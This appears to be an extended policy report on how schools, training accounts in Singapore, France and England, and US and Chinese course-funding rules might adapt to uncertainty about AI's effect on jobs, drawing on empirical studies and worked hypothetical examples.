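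The best-known evidence that general schooling benefits workers later in life comes from Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*. They used a 1990s survey of adults in 11 countries that recorded schooling and work and tested literacy. Young men with vocational schooling were more likely to have a job than those with general schooling. The gap shrank with age, and by about 50 the men with general schooling were more likely to be employed. The pattern was strongest in countries that rely on apprenticeships, such as Denmark, Germany and Switzerland.

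Another possible explanation is that manual work wears people out, so Hanushek and colleagues checked German data for men in the same group of occupations. They found the same pattern there and in Austrian records of workers who had lost their jobs when their plants closed.

### Who chooses each kind of schooling

Pupils who choose vocational courses differ from those who don't. They often have lower marks, and their parents are more likely to have manual jobs. Hanushek and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the gap between the two groups at different ages. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of men who have a job:

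| Age | Vocational | General | Vocational lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 | 84 | +6 |
| 55 | 70 | 76 | −6 |

Suppose men who choose general schooling would be 8 points more likely to work at any age, whichever course they took. The true effect of vocational schooling is then +14 points at 25 and +2 at 55. The method still measures the 12-point decline correctly, but vocational schooling remains a slight advantage at 55. The study is better evidence that the early advantage fades than that it reverses.

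The survey also compared men of different ages in the same years rather than following the same men through life. A 55-year-old in 1995 left school in the 1950s. If vocational schools took weaker pupils then than in the 1980s, part of the decline comes from that difference in pupils.

Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) avoided most of this problem in *General Education versus Vocational Training*. In 1973 Romania moved a large share of pupils from vocational to general schooling. The change applied to people born from the start of 1959, so they could compare men born just before and just after that date, who were otherwise alike. They used the 1992 and 2002 censuses and household surveys from 1995 to 2000. Men affected by the reform were less likely to hold manual or craft jobs, but they were no more likely to work and earned no more. In simple comparisons, Romanians with general schooling did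 better, which Malamud and Pop-Eleches attribute largely to differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't.

These men were about 30 when communism collapsed, and their economy then changed faster than AI has yet changed any economy. If general schooling makes people adaptable, it should have helped them. But they were only 43 at the second census, several years younger than the age at which Hanushek and colleagues found that workers with a general education become more likely to be employed than those with a vocational one.

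Studies in Finland and Sweden also cast doubt on the advantage of general schooling. Silliman and Virtanen (2022), in *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education*, compared Finnish applicants just above and just below the marks needed for admission. Those admitted to the vocational track earned more, and still did in their mid-thirties. They were no more likely to work in jobs at risk from automation, though the measure of risk predates today's AI. Hall (2016), in *Does More General Education Reduce the Risk of Future Unemployment?*, studied a Swedish pilot that lengthened vocational courses from two years to three and added general subjects. The extra schooling did not protect people from unemployment in the 2008 to 2010 recession. It may even have harmed pupils with low marks, probably because more of them dropped out.

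The studies with the best designs don't follow people into late career, when the benefits of general skills are supposed to appear, and the study that does has a weaker design. All of the studies compare courses for pupils of about 15 and over, so they are not evidence for teaching a trade to ten-year-olds.

English ministers are adding vocational options at that later stage. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) proposes vocational GCSEs in areas such as engineering and robotics, health care, and data and AI. The government wants to help the roughly one million young people who are not in education, work or training. The Swedish result is a reason to offer such courses to pupils who might otherwise give up on school. The courses would take up a small part of a pupil's timetable, and a minister could withdraw an outdated one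 without changing the rest of the curriculum.

### How the AI timeline changes the sum

If vocational schooling raises earnings early in a career and general schooling raises them later, the better choice depends on how long people work. Suppose a vocational course adds €2,000 a year to earnings, compared with general schooling, for the first 15 years of a 40-year career and then lowers them by €3,000 a year. These figures are invented and ignore interest.

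| Future | Vocational course compared with general schooling |
|---|---|
| Work changes slowly | 15 × €2,000 − 25 × €3,000 = −€45,000 |
| The trade disappears after 10 years, but other jobs remain | 10 × €2,000 − 30 × €3,000 = −€70,000 |
| AI takes over nearly all paid work after 15 years | 15 × €2,000 = +€30,000 |
| AI takes over nearly all paid work before the career starts | 0 |

General schooling is safer when some jobs disappear and others replace them, but it is worse for someone with only 15 years to earn, because the benefits come too late. A 16-year-old who believes Kokotajlo's forecast might sensibly take the quickest route to a wage. The forecast is little help to a ministry deciding what to teach children who are four in 2028, because if it is right, most of them would never need a wage, and their subjects can't be chosen for future pay.

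### When machines can reason

The late payoff in the table depends on general skills keeping their value, as they did when computers spread. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) explained why in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Programmers could automate work that followed explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, but they couldn't write down the rules for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or persuading a customer. Computers instead raised the productivity of people who could do those things, so employers wanted more of them. The older men in Hanushek's study had spent their working lives in that economy.

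AI models learn from examples, without needing written rules, and now do much of the reasoning that schools teach. They may therefore reduce the value of the skills that earlier machines made scarce. The evidence from jobs so far is consistent with this. Young Americans have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, such as software, and displaced workers gained more from training for less exposed ones. Many of the least exposed jobs are in manual trades, which general schooling was supposed to help people avoid.

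Defenders of general schooling can reply that it teaches social skills as well as reasoning. Deming (2017) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that the share of American jobs needing a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, while the share needing mathematics but little social interaction shrank. England's plans fit this finding, since teachers will assess pupils' speaking at the end of primary school. But Deming's data end a decade before chatbots could hold a conversation, and employers may value human contact more in nursing than in telephone sales.

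Another reply is that people need knowledge to use AI well. A pupil who understands percentages can tell that a chatbot's answer is ten times too large. This is a good reason to teach percentages in 2028, but a weaker argument about 2042, because it depends on AI still making mistakes that an 18-year-old can catch.

If AI makes reasoning less valuable by 2042, a trade learned at school in the 2030s is unlikely to be a safer choice, unless the school happens to pick one that AI and robots don't automate. This is the strongest defence of teaching general skills, because pupils may have less to regret even if those skills lose much of their value.

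### What school is for if jobs disappear

Pupils will also vote, look after their health, bring up children and use their free time in every scenario. A child who starts school in 2028 will turn 16, the planned voting age, by 2040. If AI does most paid work, these parts of life will take up more of people's time, and judging claims from politicians and AI systems may matter more.

The evidence that schooling improves them is mixed. *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos, 2004) used laws that had forced some people to stay at school longer. The extra schooling made Americans more likely to vote but had no such effect in the UK, although it led people in both countries to follow politics more closely. *The Effect of Education on Adult Mortality and Health* (Clark and Royer, 2013) studied Britain's 1947 and 1972 increases in the school leaving age and found little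 effect on health.

These studies measured the effects of an extra year at the end of school, so they can't show what would happen if schools taught health or citizenship better. They do show that ministers can't assume any kind of extra schooling will bring the benefits. The argument supports a broad curriculum, because reading, history, music and sport are worth having at any level of automation. It doesn't determine how much time older pupils should spend on vocational subjects, since pupils who take those subjects can study citizenship too.

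### Compulsory AI lessons in China

Some Chinese cities have made AI a compulsory part of school. Since September 2025, Beijing has required schools to give every pupil at least eight hours of AI teaching a year, from primary through senior secondary school. Schools can run separate lessons or fit the hours into subjects such as information technology and science. Young children try out AI tools, and the oldest pupils work on projects. China's education ministry wants basic AI education in all primary and secondary schools by 2030. In 2025, it told schools that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI generators on their own.

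Eight hours a year for 12 years comes to 96 hours, about two and a half weeks of full-time work, so the city loses little if the lessons turn out to be useless. Pupils about to finish school got some of the lessons within a year, but the first to receive all 96 hours will leave in 2037. It is too early to know whether the lessons help anyone.

Lessons about particular tools can become outdated within two or three years. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The trick soon appeared in guides to using chatbots. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason before answering, and later advised developers not to give such models that instruction. The original advice had lasted just over two years. England will take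 more than four years from commissioning its review to teaching the first lessons. At that pace, schools would have started teaching the trick after it had stopped being useful.

England's own computing courses have become dated too. According to Tes, the government called the computer science GCSE "outdated", and an earlier plan would have added the impact of AI to it from 2026. The replacement GCSE is due only three years after that.

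The ideas behind AI tools last much longer than the tools themselves. An AI model learns patterns from examples, so if the examples are skewed, its answers will be too. A teacher could have explained this in the 1990s and will probably still be able to in 2042. The English curriculum could cover ideas like this and leave specific tools to the lesson materials. Oak National Academy, a public body that produces optional lessons for schools, has agreed to update its materials for 2028 and could revise the AI lessons every year. Teachers would have to keep up with the changes, and England is already short of specialist computing teachers.

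## Personal training accounts in Singapore, France and England

A personal training account is public money that the state sets aside in one person's name to spend on courses. Because adults choose their own training, no ministry has to forecast which occupations will last, which makes the accounts appealing under deep uncertainty. A bookkeeper who expects AI to take over the work can train as a care worker, while a colleague who disagrees can learn new accounting software. The government still has to decide how much to put in each account, which courses qualify and who checks them.

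### Singapore's two credits

Singapore launched SkillsFuture, its national programme for adult learning, in 2015 and gave every citizen aged 25 or over a credit of S$500, then worth about US$360. Other subsidies cover up to 70% of a course fee, and the credit goes towards the rest. On a S$2,000 course with the full subsidy, the learner owes S$600, or S$100 after using the credit. In 2020 the government added a one-off S$500, which expired at the end of 2025.

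In May 2024 Singapore introduced a much larger credit of S$4,000 for citizens aged 40 and over, who had often left education decades earlier. According to the Ministry of Education's *Base and Mid-Career tiers of SkillsFuture Credit*, people can spend the smaller base credit on more than 28,000 courses, but the S$4,000 only on about 7,000 that the ministry thinks will do more for their job prospects.

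A long full-time course costs a student lost salary as well as fees. Since 2025, people aged 40 and over in full-time training have been able to claim half their average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for a lifetime total of 24 months. In March 2026 the government added S$300 a month for part-time students, according to *MOE Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (Puthucheary, 2026), a speech by an education minister.

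Singapore also reorganised the programme in 2026, merging its skills agency with its job-placement agency on 1 July. In *Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill* (Tan, 2026), the manpower minister argued that AI is changing job requirements "at a pace that no single institution can fully anticipate", so people must invest in their own skills throughout their careers. In September the new agency launched more than 200 AI courses, with six months' free use of premium AI tools, according to the Straits Times' *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses* (Tan, 2026). Selecting these courses still involved forecasting which skills workers would need. CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026) reports that the larger credit will also cover more courses leading to technology, maritime and finance jobs.

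### Who used the money in Singapore

By February 2026, more than half of eligible citizens aged 30 to 75 had used some credit, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026). Take-up was helped by the deadline for a one-off top-up, which expired at the end of 2025 after five years. Close to 800,000 people, about 30% of those eligible, had used the top-up by the end of September 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *Reasons for Low Take-Up Rate of $500 SkillsFuture Credit Top-Up* (2025). The ministry's *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026) puts the share at about 40% by the end of December, so about a quarter of users first used the top-up in its last three months. Many of them probably trained because the money was about to expire, so their choices are weak evidence of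 which skills they expected to need.

Far fewer people have used the larger credit. Puthucheary reported just over 60,000 users by March 2026, roughly 3% of the approximately two million citizens aged 40 and over. In the first year, 36,000 people claimed S$24 million, according to *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Education. That is about S$670 each, a sixth of what they could have spent. About 5,300 people received the full-time training allowance in 2025.

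Singapore's government doesn't track credit use by income, but the country's Institute for Adult Learning surveyed training of all kinds. Chia, Ang and Lee (2025), in *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore*, found that 85% of degree holders had trained in 2021, compared with 24% of people who had not reached secondary education.

### Whether the training raised pay

Members of Parliament asked the education ministry in 2025 how the credit had affected users' wages. The ministry gave no wage figures and argued that employment outcomes alone can't measure success. It did report that 55% of unemployed people who took a career-change course found work within six months, but some of them would have found work without the course.

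The best evidence on pay predates the credit. *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, a study by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, compared people who trained between 2011 and 2014 with similar people who trained two years later. Both groups had chosen to train, so they were probably similar in motivation. A year after training, wages were 0.8% higher for people who completed short modules and 5.8% higher for those who completed a full qualification.

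Chia and colleagues followed 2,004 people between 2017 and 2021 and found no significant effect of training on wages. This result averages over all kinds of courses, most of them short, so it is more consistent with the 0.8% than it first seems. They also found that workers without a diploma felt more secure in their jobs after training, though these workers were the least likely to train.

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry also evaluated a scheme in which employers hire career changers and then train them. Participants' wages were 2.5% higher in the first year than they would otherwise have been, and about 6% higher during the next four years. As in the American sector programmes, the training was tied to a vacancy, which an account alone doesn't provide.

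### France abolishes its course lists

France has had training accounts since 2014. At first the state credited them in hours, and workers could choose only courses on national, regional and industry lists. *La régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), a report for the French Senate, explains that employees couldn't use courses on another industry's list. This hindered people who wanted to leave a declining industry, who needed the accounts most.

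A 2018 law abolished the lists and converted the hours into euros. From November 2019, people could buy courses directly through an app. The state adds €500 a year to the account of anyone who works at least half-time, up to a limit of €5,000. People with few qualifications or a disability get €800 a year, up to €8,000. The money can pay for any course that leads to a certificate on one of two national registers, and for some others, such as driving lessons.

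The labour ministry counted about 2.1 million courses started through the accounts in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2020. The accounts now cost about €2 billion a year, according to the Sénat's *La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)* (2026), a summary of Capus's report. The accounts have reached people who seldom get training from their employers. About 79% of users are not managers, 58% have no education beyond the school-leaving exam, and half are women.

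The Senate was more worried about what users bought. In 2025 only 17% of the courses led to a full vocational or academic qualification. Another 38% led to no certificate, and many of these were driving lessons. Most of the rest were short courses in subjects such as languages and office software. An hour of language teaching cost the state €176.50 on average, 16 times as much as an hour on a course leading to a full qualification.

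An older labour ministry study found that 35% of jobseekers who used the account had a job eight or nine months after their course, but it didn't show how many would have found one anyway. Only 57% of all users earned the certificate they had signed up for, and most of the rest dropped out. 20% of all users had no career goal.

### Fraud and the French user charge

Some training companies paid account holders to enrol on fake courses. Criminals stole people's identities and spent the money in their training accounts, and other companies sold real courses at many times their cost. Estimates of the losses from 2021 to 2025 range from €43 million to €250 million a year, or roughly 2% to 13% of spending. The lower figure counts only cases reported to the financial crime unit.

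France's parliament banned companies from cold-calling account holders in December 2022, three years after direct purchase began. Officials also tightened identity checks and made training companies obtain a quality certificate. The number of companies on the app fell from over 20,000 in early 2022 to about 14,000. The Senate found that many fraudsters have since moved to apprenticeship subsidies.

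Next the French government cut costs. A budget law of December 2022 allowed it to charge users, and its *Décret du 29 avril 2024* (2024) introduced the charge 16 months later. The charge began at €100, and jobseekers are exempt. It rose to €150 after a decree of March 2026, according to a question put to ministers in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

| Change | Year | Estimated saving in a full year |
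|---|---|---|
| User charge | 2024 | €177 million |
| No more funding for courses on starting a business | 2025 | €60 million |
| Driving lessons only for jobseekers and people with other funding, with a limit of €900 | 2026 | €302 million |
| Limits of €1,500 on short certificates and €1,600 on skills assessments | 2026 | €410 million |
| Total | | €949 million |

The savings from the 2026 changes are partly forecasts, because the new rules were only a few months old when Capus reported in July. The charge seems to have slightly reduced use of the accounts by non-managers, the group they had been unusually good at reaching.

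### England's accounts, opened and closed in 15 months

England was the first of the three countries to try personal training accounts, opening Individual Learning Accounts in September 2000. The government offered the first million people £150 towards a course if they paid £25 themselves. Later users got discounts of 20% on most courses and 80% on basic computing and mathematics. The scheme reached its target of a million accounts in May 2001, almost a year early, and people had opened about 2.6 million by the time it ended.

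The National Audit Office's *Individual Learning Accounts* (2002) describes what went wrong. The education department wanted to attract new kinds of training company, so it made registration easy and did not properly check quality. Some companies signed people up on their doorsteps or claimed money for teaching that never took place. The department had set no firm limit on the number of accounts, and spending reached about £273 million against a budget of about £200 million. Fraud and abuse may have cost £97 million, more than a third of spending and a far larger share than in France.

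In October 2001 ministers announced that the scheme would close in December. They shut it two weeks early, on 23 November, after someone offered account numbers for sale. Honest training companies lost their income almost immediately, and people who were still choosing a course lost their subsidy. Ministers promised a successor, but England never got a similar scheme.

The government plans to open a loan account in England, the Lifelong Learning Entitlement, in January 2027. People up to the age of 60 will be able to borrow the fees for four years of university-level study, £38,140 at 2025/26 rates, and spend the money on full courses or, in some subjects, single modules. They will repay a share of their income above a threshold.

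The loan will do least for many of the office workers most exposed to AI. A paralegal who already has a three-year degree will usually have one year of funding left. Borrowing may also put people off. When 22 universities tested loans for short courses from 2022, little more than 100 students enrolled. Ministers have also limited the first modules to subjects they consider priorities, including computing, so the scheme still depends on their forecast of which skills will be needed.

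### Paying for training that would have happened anyway

A subsidy has no effect on training if the person would have taken and paid for the same course without it. About half of English account users said in a government survey that they could have paid for their course without the account. Respondents may not know what they would have done, so a randomised trial is better evidence.

*The Impact of Training Vouchers on Low-Skilled Workers* (Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink, 2014) reports an experiment in the Netherlands that gave randomly chosen workers €1,000 vouchers. The vouchers raised the share of workers who trained over two years by almost 20 percentage points, from 45%. But almost 60% of the money went to training that would have happened anyway. If each voucher was fully spent, each additional trainee cost about €2,500. Workers who got the vouchers chose more general courses, and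 their wages did not measurably rise.

Singapore has published no such estimate. Roughly 250,000 people first used the expiring top-up in the last three months of 2025, yet the number of people in state-supported training rose by only 51,000 over the whole year. Many of the late users may have spent the credit on courses they would have taken anyway, but the gap could also have other causes, such as the total leaving out some online subscriptions that the credit covers.

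The French user charge is meant to discourage people who care little about the course, but it also discourages people who can't afford it. A charge that rises with income would be fairer, though officials would have to check incomes.

### How quickly each scheme changed

Training accounts are much easier to correct than degrees or school curricula:

| Decision | Time from announcement or law to effect |
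|---|---|
| England closes its accounts, 2001 | 1 month |
| France limits spending on some courses, 2026 | 5 days from the budget law to the decrees |
| France introduces a user charge, 2022–2024 | 16 months |
| Singapore extends the allowance to part-time courses, 2025–2026 | about 13 months |
| Singapore offers free AI tools with courses, 2026 | about 7 months |

The French limits came quickly because France compétences (2026), the agency that pays for the accounts, was working to that year's budget, which became law on 19 February. *Les mesures sociales de la loi de finances pour 2026*, a guide by the law firm CMS, dates the decrees to 24 February. Overspending was the warning sign in France and England because it shows up within months. None of the three countries had an equally quick measure of whether people were choosing useful courses.

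Governments can also lower the risk by checking courses before they pay. Singapore approves courses in advance, and it recently tightened the rules to make training companies involve employers in designing them. Advance approval didn't keep criminals out entirely. In 2017 a gang used shell companies to claim nearly S$40 million from a separate Singapore scheme that gives training grants to employers. Checks also take time, so a strict approval process could leave people with outdated courses when AI changes a job quickly.

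### Whether people forecast better than ministries

People know things that a ministry doesn't, such as whether they would enjoy nursing or which local firms are hiring, but they have no obvious advantage in forecasting AI. None of the evaluations from Singapore, France or England tests whether account holders chose growing occupations more often than officials would have.

Accounts could still reduce regret by spreading people across occupations. Suppose 1,000 displaced office workers can train for occupation A or B, and AI will take over one of the two within five years. If a ministry sends all 1,000 to A, up to 1,000 people will have trained for nothing. If the workers choose for themselves and split evenly, 500 will have trained for nothing, whichever occupation AI takes over. But a ministry could also split the places evenly. And if the same news stories persuade 900 workers to choose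 A, up to 900 will have trained for nothing, almost as many as if the ministry had sent everyone there.

People seem to follow the same news when choosing training. Information and communications was the most popular field among Singapore's credit users in 2025, when job prospects were already worsening for young software developers in the United States. Food services and security, which AI may automate more slowly, were also popular. These choices spread the risk somewhat, but it is not yet known whether the mix was a good one.

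The French Senate regards driving lessons as a poor use of training money, but a driving licence is in one sense a general skill, since it helps plumbers, home carers and sales representatives get to work. The new rules keep the subsidy for jobseekers, who probably gain most from it.

Capus proposes a compromise in which employers, industries, regions and the state add money to the account when someone chooses a course that these funders think the country needs. If a ministry backs the wrong occupation, it wastes the top-up, but people who disagree can still train for something else. That is better than the old lists, which ruled out other choices. So far, these funders have paid only about 4% of the accounts' costs.

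The accounts are also too small for someone who has to change occupation more than once. A French worker who spends the full €5,000 needs ten years to build it up again. If AI automates the new occupation after four years, the account will hold €2,000.

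## Rules for opening and closing courses in the United States and China

Training accounts let people choose their own courses, but the government still decides which courses public money can buy. The United States and China have both recently changed how they make that decision. American officials look mainly at how a course's past students fared, while Chinese officials look mainly at which industries they expect to grow.

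### Workforce Pell grants

Pell Grants are federal grants that help Americans from low-income families pay for college. A budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 extended them to shorter courses from July 2026. The new "Workforce Pell" grants pay for courses that last at least eight weeks but less than 15, with 150 to 599 hours of teaching, according to the US Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell* (2026).

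The state governor approves each course first, after consulting the state's workforce board. The governor has to find that the course prepares people for a high-skill, high-wage or in-demand occupation and meets employers' hiring requirements. The course must also lead to a recognised certificate and count towards a longer qualification. The US Secretary of Education then checks its results:

| Test | Threshold |
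|---|---|
| Completion | At least 70% of students finish within one and a half times the normal length |
| Job placement | At least 70% have a job in the second quarter after leaving; from 2029–30 it must be in the occupation they trained for or a comparable one |
| Price | Tuition and fees are no higher than graduates' "value-added earnings" |

Value-added earnings are the median annual earnings of grant holders who finished the course and are working, minus 150% of the poverty line for a single person. HR Dive reports that this deduction was $22,590 for 2024. If graduates earn $30,000, the course can cost up to $7,410. If their earnings fall by 10% to $27,000, the limit falls by 40% to $4,410. A college charging $5,000 would then have to cut its price or give up the grants. The calculation also adjusts for local living costs.

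Colleges could begin offering Workforce Pell grants on 1 July 2026. Each governor must first publish a process for judging courses. The New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Simplified Workforce Pell Final Rule* explains the requirements to the state's colleges. A course must have run for 12 months before a college applies, so the grants can't help launch training for a new occupation. The price limits start in 2030–31.

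### The earnings test for degrees

The same law created an earnings test for nearly all courses, including degrees, whose students take federal loans. According to the Department of Education, graduates of an undergraduate course must earn more than the typical person with only a high school diploma. Graduates of a postgraduate course must earn more than the typical person with a bachelor's degree.

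The Department of Education published the detailed rules on 1 July 2026, in a second document with the same main title. Officials judge a course by its students' median earnings in the fourth tax year after they finish. A course that fails in two out of three consecutive years loses access to federal loans. These courses can also lose Pell Grants if they account for more than half of a college's federally aided students, or more than half of its federal student aid, in two out of three years.

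Colleges had to submit their data by 1 October 2026, and the department will calculate the first results in early 2027. Courses that fail in both 2027 and 2028 will lose access to loans from the 2028–29 academic year, according to IHEP's *How ED’s Final Accountability and Transparency Rule Will Help Students*. Colleges have 30 days to appeal, for example if they believe the department counted the wrong graduates, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*.

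### From a fall in hiring to a loss of funding

Suppose hiring in an occupation collapses in January 2031. The second quarter after leaving begins that month for students who finished a short course in July 2030, and in October 2031 for those who finish in June 2031. The whole 2030–31 class therefore faces the weaker job market, and the last data on their jobs are from the end of 2031. If the state needs six months to collect and certify the data, the Secretary can rule in mid-2032. Grants then stop at the end of the next payment period, by about October 2032.

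The price test uses earnings from the first full tax year after the academic year in which students finished. For example, the 2031 earnings of students who finished in 2029–30 set the price limit from July 2033.

The degree test takes longer, and its timing depends on who loses income. The first test, in early 2027, probably uses 2025 earnings, because the rules exempt courses for tipped occupations while the data are from 2025 or earlier, and Whiteboard Advisors' *ED finalizes new accountability rules for all based on earnings* describes that exemption as a one-year delay. With the same lag, the department would test 2031 earnings in early 2033.

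| Test | Evidence used | Money stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Pell, job placement | Jobs held in 2031 | About October 2032 | 1¾ years |
| Workforce Pell, price | Earnings in 2031 | July 2033 | 2½ years |
| Degree test, if people who graduated in 2027 also lose income | Earnings in 2031 and 2032 | July 2034 | 3½ years |
| Degree test, if only new graduates are affected | Earnings in 2035 and 2036 | July 2038 | 7½ years |

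The last row is the closest to what has happened to young American programmers, whose employment fell while older colleagues kept their jobs.

The degree test may also miss the collapse entirely, because the department counts only graduates who are working. Suppose that 90 of every 100 accounting graduates once worked as accountants for $60,000 a year. After the collapse, 40 still do, 20 work in shops for $30,000 and 40 have no job. The median salary among the 60 who are working is still $60,000, so the degree passes even though the number of graduates working as accountants has more than halved.

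### Tests that fail good courses

The job placement test reacts sooner but gives more false alarms. Colleges and others who commented on the draft rules pointed out that one student can decide the result of a small course. If each of ten students has an 80% chance of finding a job, the course will still miss the 70% threshold about 12% of the time. They proposed a warning year, so that a course would lose its grants only after failing twice in a row, but the department refused. With a warning year, bad luck alone would cause the same course to lose its grants about 1.5% of the time, but a course that really had stopped leading to jobs would keep its grants for another year.

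A recession causes a similar problem. If the collapse of January 2031 were a general slump, courses would lose their grants in autumn 2032, when many unemployed people might want to retrain, and colleges could not restore the grants for two years. The department replied that it has no authority to suspend the thresholds in a downturn because Congress wrote them into law.

The rules also leave a loophole for weak courses. A college can't relaunch a failed course for two years, but the ban covers only courses in the same field that lead to the same occupations. One commenter warned that a college could relabel a failed lorry-driving course as training for bus drivers.

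### How China revises its degrees

China's universities choose which degrees to offer, but the Ministry of Education has to register or approve each new one. Applications open in July, the ministry publishes the results the next spring, and students enrol that autumn. Universities normally have to announce their plans a year before applying, which the ministry says prevents a rush into fashionable subjects (ministry explanation reprinted in Hangzhou Normal University's bulletin *高教动态*, 2025).

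This makes new degrees slow to introduce. A university that announces its plans in July 2027 can apply in July 2028, enrol students in autumn 2029 and produce its first graduates in 2033, six years after the announcement. Provinces can shorten the process by vouching for urgently needed degrees, which made up about a third of applications in the 2024 round. The ministry can also ignore the timetable for national priorities. In September 2024, after the deadline, it guided six universities to create a degree in low-altitude technology, which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. The first students were due to start in 2025 and graduate in 2029.

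China's reform plan *普通高等教育学科专业设置调整优化改革方案* (2023), issued in February by the Ministry of Education and four other government bodies, set a target of adjusting about 20% of all degree programmes by 2025. It told provinces to suspend recruitment to programmes whose graduates had too low an employment rate, and said that programmes with no new students for five years would be removed. China therefore uses past results too, but the plan gave no exact employment threshold. It also asked government departments to forecast demand for workers and publish warnings about shrinking industries.

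The ministry has reported far more change than the target required:

| Period | Programmes opened | Programmes closed or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 round | 1,839 | 3,648 (1,428 closed, 2,220 suspended) |
| 2021 to 2025 | 10,200 | 12,200 |

Chinese universities offered about 62,800 programmes in spring 2025. By April 2026, the ministry had counted cumulative programme adjustments of more than 30% over five years and, for the first time, more than 10% in a single year, according to China University of Mining and Technology's *高校改革与发展参考* (2026).

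The target measures only the amount of change, so opening an AI degree that nobody needs counts towards it, as does closing a programme that has had no students for years.

### AI degrees, translation and the rest

Hangzhou Normal University's bulletin also lists how often universities opened and closed each degree between 2021 and spring 2025:

| Degree | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 322 | 0 |
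| Software engineering | 48 | 8 |
| English | 37 | 28 |
| Translation | 36 | 12 |
| Accounting | 34 | 8 |
| Internet of things | 34 | 20 |
| Japanese | 20 | 29 |
| Information management and information systems | 10 | 122 |
| Fashion design | 6 | 54 |

In figures to spring 2025, three times as many Chinese universities opened a translation degree as closed one, and the most frequently closed degree, information management, is a computing subject. These figures suggest a less dramatic change than the purge of AI-obsolete degrees described in news reports. *China’s universities cut 12,000 ‘obsolete’ degrees amid race to embrace AI era* (Yang, 2026), for example, reports that universities dropped arts and languages in favour of technology. However, the figures leave out suspensions, which outnumbered closures in the 2024 round, so translation may already have been shrinking.

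The cuts to translation seem to have become more serious since then. *University programmes are disappearing as new AI-focused courses emerge* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists translation, photography, illustration and fashion design among the disappearing degrees. Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Adjust Foreign Language Schools to Expand Into New Fields* reported on 3 December 2026 that a growing number of universities are merging their language schools with other departments, partly because of AI. Wuhan Textile University, for example, has combined foreign languages with media and communication. A merger depends less on predictions about AI than closing the degree does, because it keeps the language teaching and gives students other marketable skills.

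### The two systems in three scenarios

The invented accounting degree shows how each system copes with a wrong forecast. Suppose the first job losses appear in January 2031.

In the slow scenario, where AI takes over little accounting work for 20 years, the American test works well. Accountants keep earning far more than people with only a high school diploma, so the loans continue. China does equally well if officials leave accounting alone, as they largely have so far. But if they close the degrees because they expect rapid automation, the country will be short of accountants, and a university that decides to reopen its degree will usually need six years to produce new ones.

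In the medium scenario, half the work disappears over ten years. If accounting graduates earn $60,000 and people with a high school diploma earn $36,000, the graduates' median would have to fall by 40% before the degree failed the American test. Loans would probably remain available to everyone who wanted them, so students would have to notice the decline themselves. Chinese officials could instead close one accounting programme in 20 each year. Their system suits this scenario best, provided they recognise that it is happening.

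In the fast scenario, nearly all accounting work is gone by January 2034, but American loans stop in July 2034 at the earliest. If Chinese universities apply to close their accounting programmes in July 2031, six months after the first losses, they still admit a class that autumn, which graduates in 2035. To avoid graduating any accountants after January 2034, they would have to apply by July 2029, 18 months before the first losses. Few officials could be sure enough of the fast scenario at that point to justify closure.

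Short courses do better in the same scenario. A 12-week bookkeeping course would lose its Workforce Pell grants in about October 2032, more than a year before the work disappears, and its last students would lose only 12 weeks.

### Low-paid work that people need

Critics of the American test object that pay is a poor measure of what a job is worth to other people. A course for nursery workers could fail the test because nurseries pay badly, even in a town with too few nursery places. Hairdressing schools were among those most at risk, partly because tips made their graduates' earnings hard to measure. The one-year delay helps them only briefly.

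The test may also steer students toward the wrong courses if AI advances quickly. Courses that lead to well-paid office jobs pass it easily, but those jobs are often highly exposed to AI, while many caring jobs are less exposed but pay little. A college that drops childcare to protect its funding and expands business administration would improve its results now but might leave its students worse off in 2035.

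Defenders reply that students shouldn't borrow for a course that leaves them earning no more than if they had never enrolled. The government isn't banning such courses, and most of their students can still use Pell Grants. A state that needs more nursery workers could pay for their training directly, or raise their wages, which would help them more than a loan.

Others think the test is too weak. TICAS's *Department of Education’s Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* cites the department's estimate that one change will leave an extra $10 billion in Pell Grants going to courses with poor results. TICAS, which campaigns on college affordability, wants failing courses to lose Pell Grants as well as loans. Colleges want those courses to keep the grants, and their main association, ACE, argues in *ED Finalizes Rule Tying Federal Aid to Graduate Earnings* that Congress meant to take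 away only the loans.

The department also dropped an older test that compared graduates' debts with their earnings. A degree whose graduates earn $1,000 more than people with a high school diploma now passes even if those graduates owe $100,000. Workforce Pell is better designed on this point because it compares a course's price with what its graduates earn.

### Fashionable degrees

The main danger in China is that hundreds of universities act on the same forecast. The six universities with the first low-altitude degrees planned to admit an average of 60 students each. If the 322 new AI degree programs each admit that many, they will add about 19,000 graduates a year. Huanqiu's *多所本科高校宣布扩招 AI智能类成新增专业风口* (2026) reports that several universities have added places in robotics, computing and AI.

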